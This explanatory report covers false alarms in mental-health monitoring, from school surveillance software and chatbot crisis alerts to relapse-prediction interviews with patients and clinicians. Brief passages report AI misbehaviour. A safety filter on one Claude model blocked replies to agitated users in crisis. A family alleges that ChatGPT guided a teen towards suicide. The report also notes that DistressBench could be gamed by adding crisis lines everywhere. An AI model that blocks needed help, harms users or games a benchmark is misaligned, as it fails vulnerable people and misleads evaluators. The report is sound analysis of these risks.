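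Such figures are rare because, as Lurye reports, companies do not disclose their false alarm rates. The Lawrence district has since switched to another product, Managed Methods. When a local newspaper requested records that might explain the change, the district asked for nearly $13,000 to provide them, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment* (2026).

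Gaggle flagged about 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, or 10% of the district's enrolment, within a year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction. One pupil there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

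### From a counsellor's chat to a night in jail

A counsellor in Vancouver defended even the false alarms because they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. A school can accept a lot of false alarms if they lead only to friendly conversations.

In Tennessee, Gaggle raised a false alarm over a 13-year-old girl's joke. Classmates had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican, and when one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest and 20 days at an alternative school.

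Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended, which is to step in before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". The police response did most of the harm, but a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which makes the gentle response Patterson wanted hard to carry out.

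Alerts can also lead to detention in hospital. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, and 72 cases ended in involuntary hospitalisation, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, but the figures don't show how many. A lawyer who spoke to Lurye said many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

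Monitoring can harm pupils even when the alert is correct. The Independent reported that after a records request in Vancouver, journalists accidentally received access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could read.

### How ChatGPT alerts a parent or friend

ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes. Since May 2026, it can also alert someone an adult user has chosen, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. Instagram has a simpler system based on searches, which Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) explains.

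| | ChatGPT, teenagers | ChatGPT, adults | Instagram, teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Possible signs that the teenager is thinking about self-harm | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | A few searches about suicide or self-harm in a short time |
| **Human review before the alert** | Yes | Yes, ideally within an hour | None mentioned |
| **Recipient** | Linked parent, unless they opt out | One adult who has agreed to the role | Parent who uses supervision tools |
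| **Published error rate** | None | None | None |

Suppose Nora's sister has agreed to be her trusted contact. Nora asks ChatGPT how to tell a new partner about a winter, years ago, when she planned to kill herself. If the software wrongly flags this as a current plan, ChatGPT tells Nora that it may notify her sister and suggests ways Nora could start a conversation with her. A trained reviewer then checks the case, and if the reviewer also sees a serious concern, the sister gets a short message. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*, the message says that Nora may be going through a difficult time and asks her sister to check in. It explains that the concern is about suicide but includes no transcript.

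The reviewer does the same job as EMPOWER's triage clinician, but apparently without talking to the person. The review can protect the sister from a false alarm, but Nora has already received the warning and may decide not to mention that winter to ChatGPT again. The lack of a transcript protects Nora's privacy, but without one her sister can't judge whether to ring tomorrow or drive over tonight.

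These alerts would also miss most of the signs Nora's relapse system monitors. If she became manic and wrote to ChatGPT at four in the morning about her plans for three new companies, her sister would not be notified, because only talk of self-harm triggers an alert.

OpenAI acknowledges that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and argues that this is better than staying silent. That may be right, but parents can't judge it without knowing how many false alarms to expect. Meta also prefers to err on the side of caution, but says unnecessary notifications could make the alerts less useful overall, which is the concern about alarm fatigue.

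### One million users

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the same share would be at least 1.5 million.

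Take one million users and a hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Of the 1,500 people who show such signs, it flags 1,350. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which makes 9,985 false alerts, so by Bayes' rule its PPV is 12%. Now add a reviewer who confirms 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones:

| Per million users in one week | Detector alone | Detector, then reviewer |
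|---|---|---|
| **True alerts** | 1,350 | 1,215 |
| **False alerts** | 9,985 | 499 |
| **People missed** | 150 | 285 |
| **PPV** | 12% | 71% |

At five minutes a case, the reviews would take about 945 hours a week, or full-time work for 27 people. OpenAI describes its team as small. Only teenagers with linked accounts and adults with a trusted contact can set off a notification, which reduces the work. The company's real trigger may also be much stricter than the one assumed here, which would reduce the work further but miss more people.

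The base rate is uncertain. OpenAI warns that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate substantially. If the true share were half as large, the detector's PPV would fall to about 6%. The company also accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

A true alert in this example means only that the signs are present. Most people who write about suicide in a given week will not attempt it that week, so the PPV for an attempt would be far lower, as it is for the clinical models that predict suicide from health records.

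False alarms would also accumulate. If errors were independent from week to week, about 40% of people who never showed such signs would have at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the errors would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists, nursing students and those who, like Nora, have a past episode to talk about.

### Missed referrals and needless ones

Developers are under strong pressure to miss fewer people in distress. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided their teenager to take his own life. It also describes a test in which general-purpose chatbots gave no appropriate referral in about 25% of conversations with simulated teenagers.

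*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and listed what a good reply should contain. In 35.3% of conversations where a model recognised the crisis, its final reply still missed at least one of the listed steps towards help, such as a specific crisis line or safety measure. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

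The main failing in the 35.3% of cases counted as incomplete was generic or partial guidance, rather than the lack of any referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases and found that 94.5% pointed the user to some human help during the conversation, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered nothing, which would be about 2% of all the crises that models recognised.

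Some of the omissions may not have been failings. When researchers showed the models a reply that included a missing step and asked which reply was better, the models' explanations gave reasons for leaving the step out in 39% of cases. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the clinician or the model had the better judgement. They also tested the models without their consumer apps, some of which add banners with crisis resources. In August 2026, Transluce tested 77 versions of AI systems on simulated users in crisis and found that newer models connect people with human support much more often than older ones.

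Every simulated user in DistressBench is in crisis, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. A developer who wanted a higher score could add a crisis line to every reply about sadness with little penalty. The scoring rewards repetition, because only the final reply counts. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations that Rein and colleagues examined, an earlier reply had pointed the user to help and the last one didn't repeat it. Longer replies also tended to score higher. To measure false alarms, a benchmark would also need ordinary conversations, including some that mention suicide harmlessly.

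In the million-user example, lowering the threshold might raise sensitivity from 90% to 95% and reduce specificity from 99% to 97%. The detector would then find 75 more people and give 19,970 more false alerts, or about 266 for each extra person found. That may be acceptable if an alert only displays a phone number in the chat. It almost certainly isn't if an alert sends a message to the user's mother, and even 27 reviewers couldn't keep up with the alerts. A company should therefore set a lower threshold for showing a helpline message than for contacting anyone else.

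Stricter filters can fail people in crisis too. In the DistressBench test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts because of a filter presumably meant for safety. The filter blocked 34% of attempts in conversations where an angry or frightened user grew more agitated, but less than 1% in those about planning suicide. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned an empty reply in 1.7% of attempts.

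### When the helpline message keeps appearing

A helpline message is also an alert, and the person in distress may learn to ignore it. Someone who writes to a chatbot about low mood every night could see the same number 50 times in two months. There seems to be no published study of whether people take less notice of the message after seeing it repeatedly.

The nearest evidence comes from Ancker and colleagues' study of primary care clinicians, who almost never accepted a drug warning they had already overridden. But the facts behind a repeated drug warning have often stayed the same, while a person who didn't need a helpline in March may need one in April. If earlier false alarms have led that person to stop reading the message, they will miss it when they need it.

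Repeated referrals could also feel like rejection. The psychiatrist John Torous says in Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that chatbots usually respond to a person in crisis by telling them to "go somewhere else". Someone who has already called the helpline and found it unhelpful may take another referral as a refusal to listen. Rein and colleagues cite research in which clinically inadequate refusals discouraged people from seeking help. Users could also learn which words trigger the message and avoid them, which would make the detector less sensitive for the people it had previously identified.

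ChatGPT now uses safety summaries to recognise risks that become clear only over time. When OpenAI tested whether the summaries affected everyday replies, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but it doesn't cover the small group of users who repeatedly see crisis messages.

A chatbot company could study that group by randomly varying how soon the full message reappears for users at low risk, while always showing it if their risk rises. It could then compare how many people open the link the first, fifth and twentieth time they see the message. Clicks alone would not be conclusive, because someone who ignores the twentieth message may have saved the number after the first.

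## What patients and clinicians say about false alarms

Click counts can show that people have stopped opening a message, but not why. In interviews, patients and clinicians have predicted that they would start ignoring alerts that were often wrong. Some patients also feared what their care team might do after a false alarm, while others thought an unnecessary phone call would do no harm.

### Fifty-eight people with psychosis

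CONNECT is a British research programme that is building a system to predict relapse of psychosis from phone questionnaires and passive sensing. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* reports the programme's interviews with 58 people with psychosis in Manchester, Glasgow, Edinburgh, London, Sussex and Wales between November 2022 and November 2023. The median interview lasted 43 minutes. Interviewers explained how software learns from data, using YouTube and Netflix as examples, and how it could alert a clinician to a coming relapse, then asked people what they thought of the idea. People who had experienced psychosis helped sort the answers into themes.

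Most participants would forgive early mistakes. One pointed out that YouTube had taken years to get its algorithm right. But they expected the system to improve, and they thought repeated errors would lead patients and staff to disregard it. One compared it to the boy who cried wolf. Another predicted that clinicians who got daily alerts, some of them wrong, would be reluctant to take notice.

Patients and clinicians could lose patience with false alarms before the software got much better, because it would have few relapses to learn from. A nurse with 30 patients would see only 15 or 16 relapses a year, whereas YouTube learns from a vast number of viewers.

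One participant had stopped engaging with the stress detection feature on their wearable device after repeated inaccuracies, and wondered whether they would do the same with relapse alerts. This is an account of real behaviour, but it comes from one person, and ignoring a stress alert carries little risk. The same person might take a warning of psychosis more seriously.

The other participants were mostly predicting how they would react to a system that nobody had used. Interviews can reveal why people might ignore an alert and what they fear about alerts, but not how often they would ignore one. (In the laboratory, people did ignore unreliable alarms, but much less when they could check them.) The volunteers may also have been unusually interested in monitoring, and a minority did not seem to understand how the software would work, even after further explanation.

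### What a false alarm might lead to

One participant feared feeling "blamed or singled out for something that I haven't done". Others worried that clinicians would double their medication or detain them in hospital. These fears often came from experience. Participant E009 had been detained and forced to have injections, and thought an algorithm could give clinicians "ammunition". E009 was now getting on better with the care team and didn't want an alert to spoil that.

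In one harmful false alarm that involved no software, a participant's mother misread a stressful day and phoned the care team without calling her child first. Three staff were soon waiting to detain the participant, and the hospital would not let the participant go until the mother wrote to explain her mistake.

A false alarm could also do harm even if only the patient saw it. One person said that if an app told you that you were going to relapse, you might start to expect it, and thinking about it constantly would make it more likely. Nobody in the interviews had relapsed this way, and people given EMPOWER ended its trial less afraid of relapse than those in usual care. But EMPOWER's messages avoided mentioning risk, and a message that just said "you are relapsing" could have a different effect.

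Another participant liked the idea of alerts but thought that if he was in a bad mood, an alert might make him switch off his phone. If the service treated missing data as a warning sign, switching off the phone could trigger another alert.

People also worried about their medical records. One would use the system only if wrong information did not stay on the record. A false alarm that nobody corrects could mislead a clinician years later, when no one remembers that a deadline or noisy neighbours caused it.

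### Why some people didn't mind

Other participants saw little problem with a false alarm. One said that if the team got in touch, "I can tell them that I'm fine." Another wanted "a wee telephone call" from the community nurse. Some would welcome a false alarm as a reminder to look after themselves.

People who trusted their care team expected an alert to lead to a conversation, while people who had experienced coercion expected a decision made without them. One participant, who had known both kinds of team, expected the system to be useful with the supportive one but thought it would have put them in hospital with the other. The CONNECT researchers concluded that trust in the team mattered more if the software wasn't very accurate.

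Trust therefore affects where a service should set its threshold. If Tom has been detained before and a false alarm harms him five times as much as it harms a patient who trusts the team, his threshold should rise from 4.8% to 20%, assuming he would benefit equally from a true alert. On average, only System B's alerts would still be worth sending to him.

A service could also make false alarms less harmful to Tom by promising never to change his medication or detain him because of an alert alone. The CONNECT researchers suggest that patients could write down in advance what they want to happen after an alert.

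A conversation with a clinician doesn't always settle whether an alert was right. One participant said they would have to explain to the doctor why they didn't feel ill, or "face facts" that the computer was right. Participant E009 thought it was sometimes best not to tell psychiatrists everything.

### Misses and false reassurance

Several participants thought a missed relapse was worse than a false alarm, because they could talk to someone about a false alarm. A miss could also create "a false sense of security". One person imagined getting worse while believing they were getting better, and another thought they might no longer want help by the time they noticed. A woman who heard voices said they didn't like her talking about her mental health. If the system gave no alert while she was becoming ill, it would seem to confirm what the voices wanted.

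Others said that if the app missed a relapse, they would be no worse off than without it, as long as they and their clinicians kept looking for signs themselves. That is true only if the app doesn't replace care they would otherwise have had.

Based on these answers, the CONNECT researchers suggest that developers may wish to favour sensitivity over specificity, as long as they tell users about the balance. That makes sense if a false alarm leads to a friendly call, but many participants doubted that anyone would have time to make one. One participant expected patients to wait for days, thinking about their appointment. Another said they would feel rejected if they thought they should be getting extra support and none came.

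An alert that staff ignore can therefore do harm, especially if the patient knows about it. If a nurse acts on a quarter of System A's alerts, about three-quarters of the patients who receive an alert would expect a call and not get one. A service without enough staff would do better to choose a higher threshold, whatever its patients say about missed relapses.

### What patients asked for

Participants wanted to know in advance how accurate the system was and what would happen when it got something wrong. They also wanted someone to tell them promptly about any mistake and apologise. One participant suggested the wording "It might not be 100% accurate". For System B, that would be honest, but it would be more informative to say that three in four of its alerts are false.

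They also wanted a person to check each alert, though they disagreed about who it should be. Some preferred a clinician who knew them. One doubted that the mental health team would know how to interpret the data and preferred a specialist. Nearly everyone agreed that using the system should be voluntary, and that refusing it should not affect a person's care. Participants also wanted to choose who received the alerts:

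| Recipient | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | May not notice a decline, especially if living alone | Could panic or find the alerts intrusive |
| The care team | Can ask how the person is and arrange help | Might overreact or do nothing |
| A relative, partner or friend | Knows the person's habits and may be able to visit | Could be frightened or start to interfere |
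| A specialist review team | Understands the data | Doesn't know the person |

One man thought his wife would be frightened to learn from an app that his mood was low. Another participant's family lived too far away to see whether an alert was wrong, so it would only make them panic. Yoo, Woo and colleagues interviewed 28 people for an American study, *Patient Perspectives on AI-Driven Predictions of Schizophrenia Relapses*, and found that patients already relied on family, friends and caregivers to spot relapse. They then showed seven of the interviewees a prototype that used their own Facebook data. The seven saw it as a way to start conversations with the people who supported them, and it can still be useful for that even with a fair number of false alarms.

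CONNECT participants also wanted a way to correct the software. Corrections would help with ordinary mistakes, but a person who is becoming manic or paranoid may reject a correct alert. If the software learned from Nora's feedback alone, she could train it to stop sending alerts when she most needed them. One participant saw this problem and suggested that patients give feedback when they were "in the right frame of mind", and that friends or family could also question the alerts.

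Participants trusted their own answers more than sensor data. One often slept until one in the afternoon simply because they enjoyed it. Another suggested that if the phone detected someone staying at home, it could ask whether they were enjoying it or had another reason. Similarly, a psychologist interviewed for Rogan, Firth and Bucci's (2024) *Healthcare Professionals' Views on the Use of Passive Sensing and Machine Learning* wanted the device to ask whether its record of a bad night felt right before it sent any alerts.

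*Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) tested this idea on one person with migraines, who wore a fitness tracker for 60 days. A simple model flagged 47 possible migraines, 29 of them wrongly. Software then asked the person roughly three questions per warning and used the answers to update the probability of a migraine. This reduced false alarms from 29 to two and lowered sensitivity from 92% to 89%. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent (it describes a fall from 61.7% to 12.5% as a 34% reduction), and results from one person are weak evidence of how the method would work for others.

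Mood is also harder to ask about than migraine. The software could more safely ask Nora about facts, such as whether she worked late or took a night flight. It should not treat "I feel great" as a reason to cancel an alert.

### People who had used the systems

Allan, Beedie and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 patients, six psychiatric nurses and one carer for *Using EMPOWER in daily life* while the EMPOWER trial was running, so the questions were no longer hypothetical. One patient, who could not reach her own nurse until the following Tuesday, was glad she could phone the trial's clinician instead. Another, who had used the app for only 21 days, didn't want people "phoning me up all the time and pestering me". Both had access to the same service, but the second patient had had difficult experiences with mental health care, which supports the CONNECT finding about trust.

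Fear of relapse varied too. One woman accepted that she might relapse but didn't dwell on it. Another dreaded it more than before, because she had made so much progress and had more to lose. Her fear may have come from her recovery rather than from the app.

The interviews probably make EMPOWER sound more popular than it was. Fourteen of the 16 patients interviewed were heavy users, and the 16 had entered data on an average of 219 days, compared with 79 for the patients Allan and colleagues did not interview. The interviews largely leave out people who gave up because the calls annoyed them, who could say the most about false alarms.

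Real alerts in bipolar disorder produced equally mixed reactions. *Recommendations for the use of long-term experience sampling in bipolar disorder care* quotes a woman in her twenties who had expected to find the questionnaires stupid if she became hypomanic. Instead, an alert about her high scores helped her admit that she needed to slow down, and she decided to email her clinician. This is encouraging for someone like Nora, although the woman already suspected that something was wrong. A clinician in the same paper was less pleased, because the alerts had arrived at a busy time and felt like an extra responsibility when patients were supposed to learn to ask for help themselves.

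Other research on mood disorders gives less information about false alarms. *The User Experience of Ambulatory Assessment and Mood Monitoring in Bipolar Disorder* combined 20 studies with 2,365 participants and found that people reported both benefits and harms from monitoring in general. For depression, *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression* describes focus groups about an app to detect relapse early. The five main themes were customisation, positivity, interventions, transparency and the burden on users. Frequent false alarms would at least add to that burden, but the themes don't show how many alerts people would tolerate.

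### Clinicians' fear of missing something

*Mental Health Professionals' Perspectives on Digital Remote Monitoring* (Ball, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), also part of CONNECT, reports interviews with 59 professionals, including 15 psychiatrists. They generally accepted that some alerts would be wrong, but one said that with a "spectacular number of false positives" they would get fed up and probably disregard the tool. Another shared the patients' fear of needless medication, and thought clinicians might respond to a false alarm by raising the antipsychotic dose of someone who would have been fine.

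Some staff believed that psychosis can return too quickly for monitoring to catch it, so they might discount even accurate alerts. Ball and colleagues suggest that some clinicians mistake the first symptoms of psychosis for early warning signs, which usually appear before those symptoms. A clinician who makes this mistake could visit Tom after a correct alert, find no psychotic symptoms and record a false alarm.

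Time was another worry. *Developing a Hypothetical Implementation Framework of Expectations for Monitoring Early Signs* (Allan, Bradstreet and colleagues, 2019) reports on focus groups with 88 staff, 40 carers and 21 patients, held before the EMPOWER trial. One staff member imagined three or more messages a day, each needing a management plan. Some professionals in Ball and colleagues' study were more hopeful. One thought a nurse could check graphs for 20 patients in half an hour, which might make a caseload easier to manage.

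Staff also feared legal blame. One of Ball and colleagues' participants spoke of ending up in a coroner's court, which investigates deaths, for failing to respond to the right information in time. One of the 15 professionals Rogan and colleagues interviewed asked how it would look in such a court if nobody had seen a warning in the data. Some staff would rather check the data when they chose than receive automatic alerts, perhaps because an alert would oblige them to act. Checking the data this way might spare them interruptions, but clinicians at Vanderbilt hardly ever responded to a suicide-risk note that didn't interrupt them.

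Fear of blame can counteract alarm fatigue, but this doesn't necessarily help patients. A nurse who worries about being blamed at an inquest may follow up every alert, but may also choose the most cautious response each time. One professional predicted that if something went wrong, people would ask why the team hadn't used the patient's location data, and that this pressure could lead to more restrictive and coercive care. A service with this problem would have a high response rate, but its false alarms would do more harm than if staff had ignored some of them.

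A lack of alerts can mislead staff as well. An EMPOWER nurse said that the app and the support around it had made him more confident that his patient could manage her own condition. His confidence may have been justified, but a professional in Ball and colleagues' study described how a team could see reassuring data, visit less often and give its time to other people. The app could then send an alert two months later, when the patient had already been getting worse for weeks.

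Staff in both studies wanted clear rules about who must respond to an alert and how. One compared this to the written crisis plans that services already use, which tell everyone what will happen. The British trial of joint crisis plans found that such plans don't work if nobody reads them. A service could put the agreed response in the alert itself. The nurse who opens it would then see, for example, that the patient wants a phone call from someone he knows, and no change to his tablets until they have talked.
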